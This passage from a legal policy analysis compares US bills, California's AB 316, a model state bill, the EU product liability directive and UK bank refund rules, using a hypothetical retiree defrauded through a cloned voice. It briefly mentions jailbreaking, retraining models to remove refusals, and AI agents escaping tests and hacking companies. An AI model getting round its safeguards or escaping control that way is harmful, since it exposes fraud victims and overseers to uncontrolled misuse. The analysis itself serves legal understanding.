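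The position of the voice app's owner is less clear. The owner did not modify the model, but it ignored the developer's requirement to collect proof of consent, and the retiree would argue that this was an intentional misuse. The owner would reply that the developer licensed the model for cloning customers' voices, and that the bill does not count an intended use as misuse. If the owner won that argument, and the developer was a party to the case, subject to the court's jurisdiction and able to pay, the judge would have to dismiss the owner and the developer would defend the case alone.

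She can argue that the app's owner is itself a developer, so the dismissal rule doesn't protect it. The bill defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system, and an application can be an AI system. The owner designed the app, including the page where customers upload a voice. Treating the owner as a developer seems the better reading of the text, and the rule would still protect businesses that merely use somebody else's finished product, such as a shop with a bought-in chatbot. Many states already let a retailer out of a product liability case when the manufacturer is available to pay.

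Under a matching rule in the bill, if a developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer is liable to the same extent as the developer and can try to recover the money from it. A company that built its service on a model from an anonymous foreign group would in effect be guaranteeing that model. Foreign developers would also have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits before offering a system there, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) notes.

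#### How much each company would pay

Where a developer and a deployer both contributed to the harm, each may be jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". This is close to a contradiction, because joint liability makes each party liable for the others' portions. If judges emphasised the word "portion", the app would owe $40,000 and the developer $20,000, as under several liability. The sponsors' section-by-section summary of the U.S. Senate's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* omits the qualification and describes ordinary joint and several liability, which would give the retiree up to $180,000.

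The bill also has no rule on whether the victim's own carelessness reduces her award, or on whether a jury may assign a share of fault to an absent criminal. Judges would have to borrow rules from state law or older federal statutes. This is a serious gap because the bill's findings list "unpredictable allocations of liability" as a problem.

The rules on contracts are clearer. A developer could not use its licence to waive a deployer's rights or to limit its own liability unreasonably. A clause capping its liability at a year's fees ($12,000 in the invented licence) would probably be unenforceable. The deployer's promise to reimburse the developer might be enforceable, since it moves liability from one company to the other without limiting it.

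The bill would give victims four years to sue from the time they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. It would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, if the suit was filed afterwards. Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* warns that this raises concerns about due process and fairness. A developer that released a model in 2024 could not have accounted for a liability rule that did not yet exist, and defendants would probably raise that objection in the first large case.

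### Senator Blackburn's Trump America AI Act

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages on March 18, 2026. It covers AI liability, child safety, copyright and data centres. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) summarises the draft, which had not reached a committee when the firm wrote two days after its release.

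Its liability rules largely follow the AI LEAD Act. Developers would face claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, and harm would include lost money and damaged reputations. The draft treats deployers as developers if they substantially modify a product or intentionally misuse it. Barnes & Thornburg describes joint and several liability when both a developer and a deployer contributed to the harm, and mentions no rule limiting each company to its own share. If the draft has no such limit, the retiree could collect her full $180,000 from either company.

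The draft would add a duty of care for chatbots and treat violations as unfair or deceptive practices under the FTC Act. It would also repeal Section 230 two years after becoming law. The repeal would help the retiree little, because the voice app's immunity is already doubtful. It would help far more if someone lost money to a scam advertisement that a platform merely carried, because Section 230 usually defeats such a claim. A candidate could also sue a platform that left up a fake video after she reported it, though she would have to meet the First Amendment's requirements for public figures.

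Another part of the draft would give every person a federal property right in their voice and likeness, with damages of up to $750,000 for each work that contains an unauthorised digital replica. The right belongs to the person whose voice was copied, so the retiree's grandchild could have a claim worth several times what the retiree lost, while the retiree would have none under this part. Similarly, Biden would have had the claim over the New Hampshire recording, rather than the voters. A victim could collect from the company that supplied the tool only if supplying it counts as using the replica.

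The new right would replace state claims over digital replicas, with exceptions for older state laws and for state statutes on sexually explicit or election-related replicas. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 would presumably survive as an older law. States could still regulate election deepfakes, but their laws would face the same First Amendment problems that led a court to strike down California's in *Kohls v. Bonta*.

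### The White House proposal to protect developers

Two days after Blackburn released her draft, the White House published its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a set of recommendations that have no legal force unless Congress acts on them. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026) reports that under the framework, states should not hold developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models", but could still enforce their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. According to The Fulcrum, the framework also recommends that Congress avoid open-ended liability that could generate excessive lawsuits.

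The retiree's case almost exactly fits the recommendation, because the caller was a third party and his use of the model was a crime. If Congress adopted it, her state-law claim against the developer would probably end. The developer would have to show that a negligence verdict counts as the state imposing liability, but the Supreme Court has often read federal laws that override state requirements to cover jury awards as well as statutes.

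Her claim against the voice app might survive, since the recommendation protects developers and the app's owner licensed its model rather than developing it. If so, she could still collect $180,000 from the owner in a state with joint liability, but only $40,000 where each company pays only its own share. A victim suing a company like ElevenLabs, which is both developer and deployer, could recover nothing, because the company would claim protection for both roles.

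Tran argues that the recommendation is hard to apply because nobody has defined where a product's design ends and a user's conduct begins. A law that requires chatbot operators to have a plan for suicidal users regulates design, regardless of what users do. Laws that require continuous monitoring of users, or safeguards that adapt to them, are easier to attack as punishment for what users did. She expects states to respond by writing narrow rules that are easy to defend.

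The complaint the Consumer Federation drafted against Speechify shows the difficulty. A state attorney general who brought it would be enforcing a consumer-protection law, which the framework allows. But the unfairness it alleges is mostly the risk that criminals will clone other people's voices, so Speechify could argue that the state was holding it responsible for the criminals' conduct. The attorney general would have the better argument, because the missing consent check is a feature of Speechify's own product, but would not be certain to succeed.

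The framework is also hard to reconcile with the administration's later support for lawsuits. Eastland reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent both argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. The two positions are compatible only if companies are liable for what their models do wrong but not for what criminals do with them. Developers would then have almost no liability for influence operations, which nearly always involve someone who intends to deceive.

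### The CLAIM Act and other drafts of 2026

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026, with a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The retiree, who never dealt with the company, is that kind of third party. But Trahan presented the draft as a response to harm caused by AI agents, and a voice app that reads out whatever its customer types is not an agent in the ordinary sense.

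The draft could matter more to the next retiree, because a scammer might give an AI agent a list of phone numbers and let it make the calls, invent the emergencies and answer the victims' questions. The main legal question would then be whether "misconduct" covers agents that obey a criminal or only agents that disobey. If it covers only disobedience, the draft would not change the law for most influence operations. A fraud victim would also need the draft's definition of harm to include lost money.

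Other measures come less close to deception:

- Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports.
- A Senate draft under negotiation in September 2026 would make the most advanced developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
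- The Great American AI Act, a House draft of June 2026 by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would bar state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)) but let states regulate how people use AI (Insurance Journal (2026)).

None of these proposals would require a voice company to check for consent. For example, the safety plans in the House draft concern catastrophic risks, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), so they would not cover a phone fraud that harms only the person who pays.

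The SCAM Act is more relevant to fraud, though its main prohibition does not specifically address AI models. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists it as introduced in both chambers. The bill would prohibit platforms from displaying fraudulent or deceptive commercial advertisements if they took payment and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them. That would give platforms a duty of care over paid scams, which the plaintiffs in the Meta cases have struggled to establish. The word "commercial" probably excludes political advertisements, and the bill would not help the retiree, who answered a phone call.

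### California's AB 316

AB 316 took effect on January 1, 2026. When a plaintiff alleges that AI caused her harm, the statute bars defendants who developed, modified or used the AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. It leaves the rest of tort law unchanged. A defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, raise other defences and offer evidence that somebody else was at fault. The statute does not create a new claim or change which injuries courts compensate.

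AB 316 removes an argument that was never strong, because a computer program cannot be sued or pay a judgment. But companies might have argued that an agent's unexpected decision was a superseding cause, and the statute prevents that. If a scammer's agent made up the story about the grandchild without instructions, neither the scammer nor the developer could tell a California jury that the agent alone was responsible.

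California now forbids companies from arguing in their defence that an AI agent chose to do what it did. They can still argue that the act was unforeseeable because no reasonable test would have revealed that the agent could do it, and this argument relies on much the same evidence. In difficult cases, a skilled defence lawyer will present that evidence in the permitted form, so the statute may change the wording of trials more than their results.

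It would not change the retiree's case. The caller chose the voice and typed the script, so no one could plausibly claim that the app acted on its own. Her advantage in California would still come from the state's older rule of joint liability for economic losses.

### A model bill with joint liability along the chain

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill for state legislatures in July 2026. It has no legal force until a state adopts it. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, drafted by Tsalidis, would treat a frontier model as a product, its developer as the manufacturer, and the model's harmful outputs as part of the product.

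If a model is defective, every developer, distributor and deployer whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm would be jointly and severally liable. A company that pays more than its share could then seek contribution from the others. Courts would divide the damages based on how much each party contributed to the defect, what it knew about the model's risks, and how close it was to the harm. The definition of a deployer includes anyone who uses a model, so a scammer could be jointly liable, and the companies would have to cover his share. A defendant would have only a weak argument that liability "to the extent" its conduct was a proximate cause limits it to its own share, because a right to contribution would be pointless if no one ever paid more than their share.

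Under the proposed statutes, misuse by strangers would count against the developer more clearly than it does under existing law. To decide whether a model is defective, a court would consider whether its refusals and filters were reasonably robust against foreseeable attempts to get round them. Those attempts include jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to defeat the model's refusals, and retraining the model to remove them. The court would also consider whether the developer tested the model, controlled access and monitored use.

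Under the bill, a developer can escape liability by proving that someone else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Ordinary fine-tuning does not qualify, and neither does any change that the developer knew, or should have known, its release would make possible. Publishers of open-weight models could rarely use the exception, since they know that people strip out safeguards. The bill treats a developer that releases weights, or that made the original model, as a manufacturer alongside whoever adapted it.

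Two other provisions would change cases like the retiree's. One would void any contract that requires another company to reimburse a frontier developer for this liability, so the voice app's promise to repay the developer would be unenforceable and the developer would bear its own share. The other would require developers to keep records of testing and use for six years. If a developer failed to produce them, the court could assume the facts were against it on any point the records would have covered. Andrew Forrest won a similar assumption against Meta only after a long dispute.

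The bill is broad, but it would probably not cover the hypothetical fraud. A frontier model must be able to perform tasks in at least two areas of thinking, such as language and planning, and must be capable of causing death, serious injury, severe psychological harm or major disruption of infrastructure if it ran without human control. The bill excludes models made and used only for one well-defined task, and a tool that turns text into one person's voice seems to fit that exclusion. A general model that writes the script, speaks in the cloned voice and answers the victim's questions might be covered.

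Even then, the retiree's claim might fail because her loss was purely financial. The bill does not define harm, so state product liability law would apply, and in many states that law doesn't compensate such losses. The factors on testing mention death, injury and property damage, but not theft by deception or election interference. Adding a sentence on financial loss, like the one in the AI LEAD Act, would make the bill far more useful to fraud victims.

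Congress could also override the bill in a state that adopted it. The House draft would block state laws "targeting artificial intelligence model development", and a statute that makes frontier developers liable for poor testing is at serious risk of falling under that phrase. Ordinary negligence law, which applies to everyone, is much less likely to be blocked.

### Whether developers should pay for other people's misuse

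Supporters of developer liability argue that the company best able to prevent misuse should pay for it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the general idea in 1970, proposing that whoever could avoid accidents most cheaply should bear their cost. The model bill's findings apply this idea to AI on the grounds that developers have almost exclusive access to a model's design, training data and test results, and use contracts to push liability onto smaller customers that can't inspect this information. The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* endorses that bill for placing accountability on the companies.

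Hawley points out that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child, and he asks why AI should be different (Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025)). The comparison suits a chatbot that harms the child using it, but it is weaker for cloned-voice fraud, where the voice model worked as intended and a criminal used it against someone else. People don't sue a car maker when bank robbers escape in one of its cars. A better argument for the retiree is that a voice company can check for the specific misuse at a modest cost, whereas a car maker can't tell which buyers will rob banks.

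The principle also doesn't always favour making the developer pay. The app was better placed than the developer to stop the retiree's caller, whereas with an open-weight model only the publisher could have done anything. A statute that directs every claim to the developer, as the AI LEAD Act's dismissal rule might, will sometimes hold the developer liable for the lack of a check that its customer should have made.

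#### The effect on innovation and small firms

Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* makes the economic case against tort liability. American software companies have grown up with little of it, mostly because they disclaim responsibility in contracts that users accept, and the essay argues that tort claims could halt that growth. It also notes that Congress and others limited liability for COVID vaccines, rocket launches and phone masts. These examples are suggestive, but they don't establish that the limits caused the innovation. The vaccine protection also came with a public fund for injured people, while a shield for AI developers alone would leave the retiree without compensation.

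The essay concludes that doing nothing is the riskiest course for developers, because judges and juries can extend liability without new legislation. One compromise it offers is a safe harbour, under which a company that follows recognised best practices cannot lose a negligence suit. Whether this would help fraud victims depends on what the practices require. The app in the retiree's case would have no protection if they included verified consent for voice cloning, but she would have no claim if the industry wrote them and required only a tick-box.

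The essay's more ambitious proposal is for AI systems to negotiate contracts that divide risk between developers and their customers, in exchange for a shield from tort claims. A reader replied that this misses the central question of what an injured stranger can recover from a careless developer without a contract between them. The objection is strong. The essay suggests that contracts could include compensation for bystanders, but the stranger would have no say in the terms, and neither company would have much reason to be generous.

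The AI LEAD Act poses a greater risk to small firms than the model bill does. It has no size threshold, so a two-person company with a voice app would face the same strict liability as OpenAI. The model bill defines a frontier developer partly by computing power, with a suggested threshold of 10^26 operations for a training run, which only the largest companies reach. But a small deployer of a defective frontier model could still be held jointly liable and have to pay all the damages. It would have a right to contribution from a wealthy developer, which makes the risk easier to bear than joint liability with a scammer.

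Pearson (2026) would instead protect end users. His comment in the *Arizona State Law Journal* proposes shielding them from negligence claims, arguing that models are too complex and unpredictable for ordinary people to answer for what they do. The shield would not help the retiree's caller, because he committed fraud on purpose. It might considerably help Paul Carpenter, who made the Biden recording. That seems the wrong result, since the danger came from the script in front of him, not from anything complex or unpredictable in the software.

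#### Open models and speech

Open-weight developers are the most exposed to any rule that counts foreseeable misuse against the maker, because neither the AI LEAD Act nor the model bill would excuse a developer for changes it could have anticipated. A university group that published a free voice model could face strict liability for frauds it had no way to detect, and would probably stop publishing in response. Supporters can fairly answer that a developer should consider that risk before releasing a model it can never recall. A legislature that wanted to protect research could replace strict liability with a negligence standard, which takes the benefits of publication into account.

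Free-speech objections to liability are stronger for political influence than for fraud. A developer facing claims for "distortion" of behaviour or damage to reputations would have good reason to make its model refuse political satire, attack advertisements and perhaps most requests that mention a candidate. The AI LEAD Act's findings describe it as setting guidelines "without implicating expressive speech", and the model bill defines outputs as products. Neither statement binds a court, because the Supreme Court has long held that a state cannot avoid constitutional limits by relabelling what it regulates.

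The First Amendment does not protect fraud. A duty to verify consent before copying a voice applies regardless of what the voice says, although it would burden parody unless the law made an exception. A statute limited to impersonation and lost money would therefore avoid most free-speech objections. None of the federal proposals is that narrow.

Hawley's support for developer liability is unusual in his party. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that he called for new AI regulation at a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, putting him at odds with many Republicans and the White House. Democrats are not united either, since Trahan has sponsored one draft that would limit state laws and another that would help people sue. Until Congress chooses, developers and users will keep arguing about whether the company, the user or both are responsible for harmful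 instructions, a question Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security described to Eastland as unsettled.

### What each measure would do for the retiree

The table uses the same fault shares as before. With those shares, she receives $180,000 under joint liability and $60,000 under several liability, if her state lets her sue for lost money.

| Measure and status in December 2026 | Who is liable, and for what | A third party's misuse | Lost money and political deception | The retiree's result |
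|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI LEAD Act:** Senate bill, not passed | Developers for defects and broken promises; deployers for substantial modification or intentional misuse | Counts against the developer if foreseeable | Lost money counts; a voter's changed behaviour might | She could sue in any state, for $60,000 or $180,000 depending on how courts read "portion" |
| **Trump America AI Act:** discussion draft | Much the same, plus anyone who uses an unauthorised replica | Much the same; Section 230 ends after two years | Lost money counts; a copied politician could sue | Probably $180,000, and her grandchild might have a separate claim |
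| **CLAIM Act:** discussion draft | Developers, for harm by their AI agents | Depends on the meaning of "misconduct" | Unclear | Probably no change, because the app was not an agent |
| **White House framework:** recommendation to Congress | Creates no liability; limits state law | Developers not liable for others' unlawful use | Would apply to both | No claim against the developer; $180,000 or $40,000 from the app |
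| **AB 316:** in force in California | Creates no liability; bars the defence that the AI acted autonomously | Defendants can still blame the user | Leaves existing rules alone | No change |
| **Model bill:** no force until a state adopts it | Developers, distributors and deployers jointly, for a defective frontier model | Weak safeguards help to prove a defect | Left to state law | Probably no change; up to $180,000 if a general model made the call and the state compensates lost money |
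| **SCAM Act:** introduced in both chambers | Platforms paid to show scam advertisements without taking reasonable steps | The platform must try to prevent it | Covers commercial deception only | No change, because she saw no advertisement |
| **Hawley-Murphy bill:** introduced | Operators and developers of AI agents, for hacking | Not aimed at deception | Neither | No change |
| **Senate duty-of-care draft:** under negotiation in September | The most advanced developers, for catastrophic risks | Not aimed at fraud | Neither | Probably no change |
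| **Great American AI Act:** House discussion draft | Large developers, through safety plans and audits | Leaves states free to regulate use | Neither | Probably no change, unless her state had adopted the model bill |

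## Product liability in the European Union and refund rules for bank fraud

Congress has not decided whether an AI model is a product, but the European Union decided in 2024 that it is. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and applies to products that first reach the EU market from December 9, 2026. It would not compensate the retiree for her lost savings, because it covers only certain kinds of harm. Since October 2024, however, British banks have had to refund most customers whom scammers trick into sending money, and the customer doesn't have to prove that any company was careless.

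A directive takes effect through national laws, and some countries are late in passing them. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, found that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by December 4. A court in a late country has to interpret its existing law in line with the directive as far as it can, but it generally can't apply the directive itself against a private company. The directive's start date also had an error. The first published text covered products that reached the market after December 9, and the old rules covered those from before December 9, so a product launched on that day would have fallen under neither. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this in May.

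A voice app that is already on sale will probably stay under the old rules until an update substantially changes it.

### Who counts as the maker

The directive defines a product to include software. Its recitals, which explain the law but are not binding, add that software is a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and that a provider of an AI system is a manufacturer (*Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024, the text sent for signature). Information is not a product, so nobody can bring a product claim over the contents of an e-book. That leaves some doubt about chatbots. A fake charity letter is information, so its victim would have to argue that the software behind it was unsafe, not that the letter was false.

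A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, or has someone else make it and sells it under their own name. The owner of the retiree's voice app would therefore be a manufacturer even though it licensed its model. This rule is simpler than the AI LEAD Act, the American bill under which the owner might get out of the case by arguing that it was only a deployer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about businesses that sell AI agents under their own brand.

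The developer would count as the manufacturer of a component, since a component can be intangible. A component maker is liable if its component made the finished product defective, but it has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product. The developer would use that defence here, because the consent check was missing from the app's upload page. The retiree would have to argue that a voice model with no built-in check is itself defective.

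Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others, also becomes a manufacturer. Unless product safety rules set a different test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a hazard. A business that retrained a voice model to remove its refusals and then sold the result would probably qualify as a manufacturer, but a scammer who did the retraining on his own computer for his own use would not, because he would not be supplying the model to anyone.

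The directive treats open models much more leniently than the American proposals would. It does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and the recitals say that posting software on an open repository does not count as putting it on the market unless it is part of a business. A university group that published a free voice model would therefore not be liable under the directive. If a company then built an app on that model, the company, not the group, would be liable for the model's defects. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a large technology company that gives away a model's weights, because the directive also covers products that a business supplies free of charge, and some of these models have licences that restrict their use, which would make it hard to call them open source.

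If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If nobody higher up the supply chain can be found in the EU, a distributor that fails to name its own supplier within a month of being asked can also be liable.

### What the injured person has to prove

Liability under the directive does not depend on carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect, and the injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The directive makes proving these easier in two ways.

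One is access to evidence. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose the evidence it has, within limits that protect trade secrets. According to the recitals, the company may also have to create documents by compiling its records. Court-ordered disclosure matters more in Europe than it would in the United States, because many European countries have nothing like American pre-trial discovery.

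The other is a set of presumptions. A court presumes that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence it was told to disclose;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule that exists to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

Once a defect is established, the court also presumes causation if the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. If the case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The recitals give the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such complexity, and add that the claimant doesn't have to explain what makes the system hard to understand. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

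These rules don't settle whether a tool is defective because a criminal can misuse it. Courts must consider a product's "reasonably foreseeable use", but the recitals give examples such as a machine operator who loses concentration or a child who doesn't know better. Their discussion of the presumption for malfunctions refers to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Cloning a grandchild's voice to steal a grandmother's savings is predictable but unlawful. The AI LEAD Act is clearer on this point and better for the victim because it refers expressly to foreseeable misuse.

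The retiree's lawyer could point to a different recital, which implies that a product can be defective if a criminal exploits a security flaw in it. But a security flaw usually harms the product's owner, and the criminal has to break into the product. The retiree's caller used the app just as its maker had built it. European courts have not had to decide this question and could reasonably go either way.

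#### When a third party is also to blame

If a court finds a defect, Article 13 of the directive provides that a company's liability is not reduced or disallowed because someone else's act also caused the damage. This favors the victim on the question that most divides American states. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. The victim's own fault can still reduce the award.

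Suppose an unsafe voice tool led to an injury covered by the directive, with damages of €100,000, and a court assigned 60% of the blame to the criminal, 20% to the app, 10% to the developer and 10% to the victim. Under several liability, the app would owe €20,000. Under Article 13, it would owe up to €90,000. Under a rule like this, the killer's 97% share of the blame in *Santelli*, the Indianapolis motel case, would not have reduced what the motel's owner owed. A company would probably not escape liability by calling the crime a superseding cause either, once the court had accepted that the defect was one of the causes.

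A contract term that excludes or limits a company's liability to an injured person has no effect, and national laws can't cap that liability either. However, a larger firm that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree in advance not to seek reimbursement from the small firm. The small firm is still liable to victims.

### Why stolen savings and lost votes fall outside

Article 6 of the directive limits compensation to death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, except property used only for work; and the loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally. According to the recitals, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination should not trigger liability by themselves.

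The directive would not cover the retiree's $200,000 because it is pure economic loss. Even if money counts as property, nothing damaged or destroyed hers, since the caller now has it. If a doctor diagnosed her with depression caused by the fraud, the directive would cover the illness and "all material losses resulting from" it, such as the cost of therapy, but not her savings, because she lost them before she fell ill. ActuIA likewise concludes that the directive does not cover customers' money lost by AI agents.

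Political deception is further outside the directive's scope. A voter deceived into staying home has suffered none of the types of damage the directive lists, and the list also omits the reputational harm to a candidate defamed by a fake video. Only natural persons can be injured persons under the directive, so a party or campaign could not claim even if its data were destroyed.

The directive therefore fits the American cases about chatbots and self-harm, or about the shootings in Florida and British Columbia, much better than it fits influence operations. A family whose child died could use all of the directive's presumptions, and the gunman's guilt would not reduce what the company owed. The retiree would have to rely on ordinary national law, which the directive does not change and which varies by country. German law generally does not require a negligent person to compensate a stranger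 for purely financial loss, while French law has no such general bar.

### What the withdrawn directive would have added

On September 28, 2022, the European Commission proposed a second measure, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. The Commission said at the time that the product rules would compensate certain kinds of damage, mainly to individuals, while the directive would cover any type of damage and any type of victim. A defrauded person, or even a political party, could therefore have used it if national law recognised the loss.

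It would have changed how such people prove their case. According to the Commission's answers to common questions, which EUbusiness reproduces, victims would have had a "presumption of causality" if they showed that someone had broken an obligation relevant to the harm and that a link with the AI's performance was reasonably likely. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems.

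The presumption would have helped the retiree only with a fairly easy part of her case, the link between the company's fault and what its AI system produced. The app's records show that it made the voice without asking for consent. She would still have had to prove that the voice caused her to pay. The proposal also let each country decide which losses count, so a German court could still have rejected her claim.

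Parliament's Internal Market Committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and its *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) made the withdrawal official that October.

The argument came back a year later, after AI agents had escaped from tests and hacked other companies. In a debate on October 22, 2026, Socialist and Green members asked for new liability rules, and the centre-right answered that the EU already had enough regulation (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela told the chamber that national governments had shown "a big reluctance" to take the old proposal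 forward, and quotes members who want to treat AI companies like the makers of exploding phone chargers. That comparison suits physical harm, which the revised product directive already covers. The gap is in cases where the only harm is financial.

### Britain's refund rule

British law addresses the retiree's problem through the banks that moved the money. Its refund rule covers authorised push payment fraud, in which a customer is tricked into ordering the transfer herself. Banks have long had to refund payments that a thief makes without the customer's permission, but victims of authorised fraud used to depend on a voluntary code. Frontier Economics (2026), a consultancy that evaluated the new scheme, describes the code as setting standards for the firms that took part.

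Since October 7, 2024, banks have had to refund fraudulent payments between British accounts made over Faster Payments, the network that most people's bank transfers use. The customer's bank refunds her, normally within five business days, and the bank that received the money pays half of the cost. This gives the receiving bank a reason to stop criminals from opening accounts, which it had little reason to do when the loss fell on another bank's customer.

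Refunds are limited to £85,000 per claim, and a bank can refuse one if it shows that the customer was grossly negligent, according to ScamSupport's *PSR APP Claim Wizard* (2026), a tool that drafts claim letters. The regulator originally planned a limit of £415,000. A bank may also deduct up to £100. Neither the deduction nor the gross negligence exception applies to customers whose vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves.

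If the retiree had lived in Britain and sent £200,000 to a British account, she could have expected £85,000 back, £42,500 from each bank, and would have lost the other £115,000. Her bank would have pointed out that she ignored its warning, which the rules expect customers to take notice of. But gross negligence is far worse than an ordinary lapse, and a jury that gave her 10% of the blame would not have thought she came close to it. If she had sent the money straight to an account abroad, the scheme would not have covered her.

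#### Results so far

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which runs the scheme, reports that banks returned £316 million in the scheme's first 18 months, to the end of March 2026. That was 88% of the money lost in the claims it counted, which implies losses of about £240 million a year.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), published on July 1, found that the refund rule was a significant reason why banks strengthened their controls, though not the only one. According to the Payment Systems Regulator, the consultancy estimated that the policy cut losses by £73 million a year and the number of scams by nearly 35,000. That is about £2,100 per scam, so most victims lose far less than the limit. Banks now reimburse 97% on claims within the rules. The figure for all claims has risen from 54% to 65%, but it remains lower because some payments are outside the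 scheme and others are subject to its limits and exceptions.

The regulator also notes that the banks with the worst fraud levels beforehand improved the most, and takes this as a sign that the incentives work. That may be right, but it is weak evidence by itself, because a bank with an unusually bad year tends to have less fraud the next year whatever the rules are.

The scheme is likely to change. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that the regulator planned a formal consultation for December 2026, partly because outcomes for victims are still inconsistent. Banks also complain that they pay for frauds that begin on other companies' services. Some want technology firms, phone companies and social media platforms to join the scheme, according to The Paypers.

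### Whether certain refunds make people careless

The main objection to the scheme is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. A customer who knows her bank will repay her has less reason to ring her grandchild before sending bail money. Refunds could also tempt people to fake a scam with a friend's help. If this happened often, the scheme would pay for more fraud than it prevented, and careful customers would bear the cost through worse terms.

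The worry is reasonable for some scams. Someone offered a suspiciously cheap phone by a stranger online might well take a chance if the bank will refund the loss. The worry is much weaker for people who believe the lie, like the retiree. She thought her grandchild was in jail, so she didn't see herself as taking a risk that a refund would cover.

So far the evidence favours the scheme. The regulator's July 2026 assessment found no sign that people had become significantly less cautious. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy finds reduction* (2026) reports that the evaluation did not find significant moral hazard or firms leaving the market.

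These findings don't rule out that the refund rule made some customers more careless. Banks were tightening their controls over the same period, so better prevention could have hidden a small increase in carelessness. Eighteen months is also a short time, and customers who haven't heard of the scheme can't become careless because of it. Still, if moral hazard were as serious as critics feared, the number of scams should have risen, but Frontier estimates that the rule reduced it. The £100 deduction and the gross negligence exception also mean that customers can still lose money.

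### Platforms in Europe and phone companies in Singapore

The EU is taking up the British banks' complaint. In November 2025, its legislators reached a provisional deal on new payment rules. Under the deal, a bank that lacks suitable fraud controls is liable for its customers' losses. A bank must also fully refund a customer who paid because a scammer posed as the bank, if the customer reports the fraud to the police and the bank (Taylor Wessing (2025)).

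Under a newer European rule, a platform that fails to take down fraudulent content after someone reports it will have to reimburse the banks that refunded the victims, according to the law firm Linklaters. In the United States, Section 230 generally keeps platforms immune even after a victim complains. The European rule works more like the American law on knowingly helping a fraud, except that a bank won't have to prove that the platform took part in the fraud. Because the platform owes the money to the bank, the victim never has to sue the platform.

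These rules do not apply yet. A European Parliament committee approved them on May 5, 2026 (MLex's *Revised EU payment services rules formally approved by lawmakers* (2026)). Most of them will apply 21 months after they enter into force, according to PwC (2026), so those will not apply before 2028. The rules would probably not have helped the retiree, because her caller posed as a relative rather than her bank, he reached her by phone, and her bank had controls that detected something was wrong.

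Singapore goes further by setting the order in which the parties bear the loss. Its Shared Responsibility Framework, guidelines from the central bank and the telecoms regulator, has applied to phishing since December 16, 2024. It lists duties for banks and mobile operators, and the regulators expect a company that breaches one to bear the loss through a "waterfall" (Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024)). The bank comes first and pays the whole loss if it failed in a duty, such as sending prompt alerts about transactions. If the bank met its duties but the mobile operator failed in one, for example by letting through text messages with a false sender name, the operator pays. If neither failed, the customer bears the loss.

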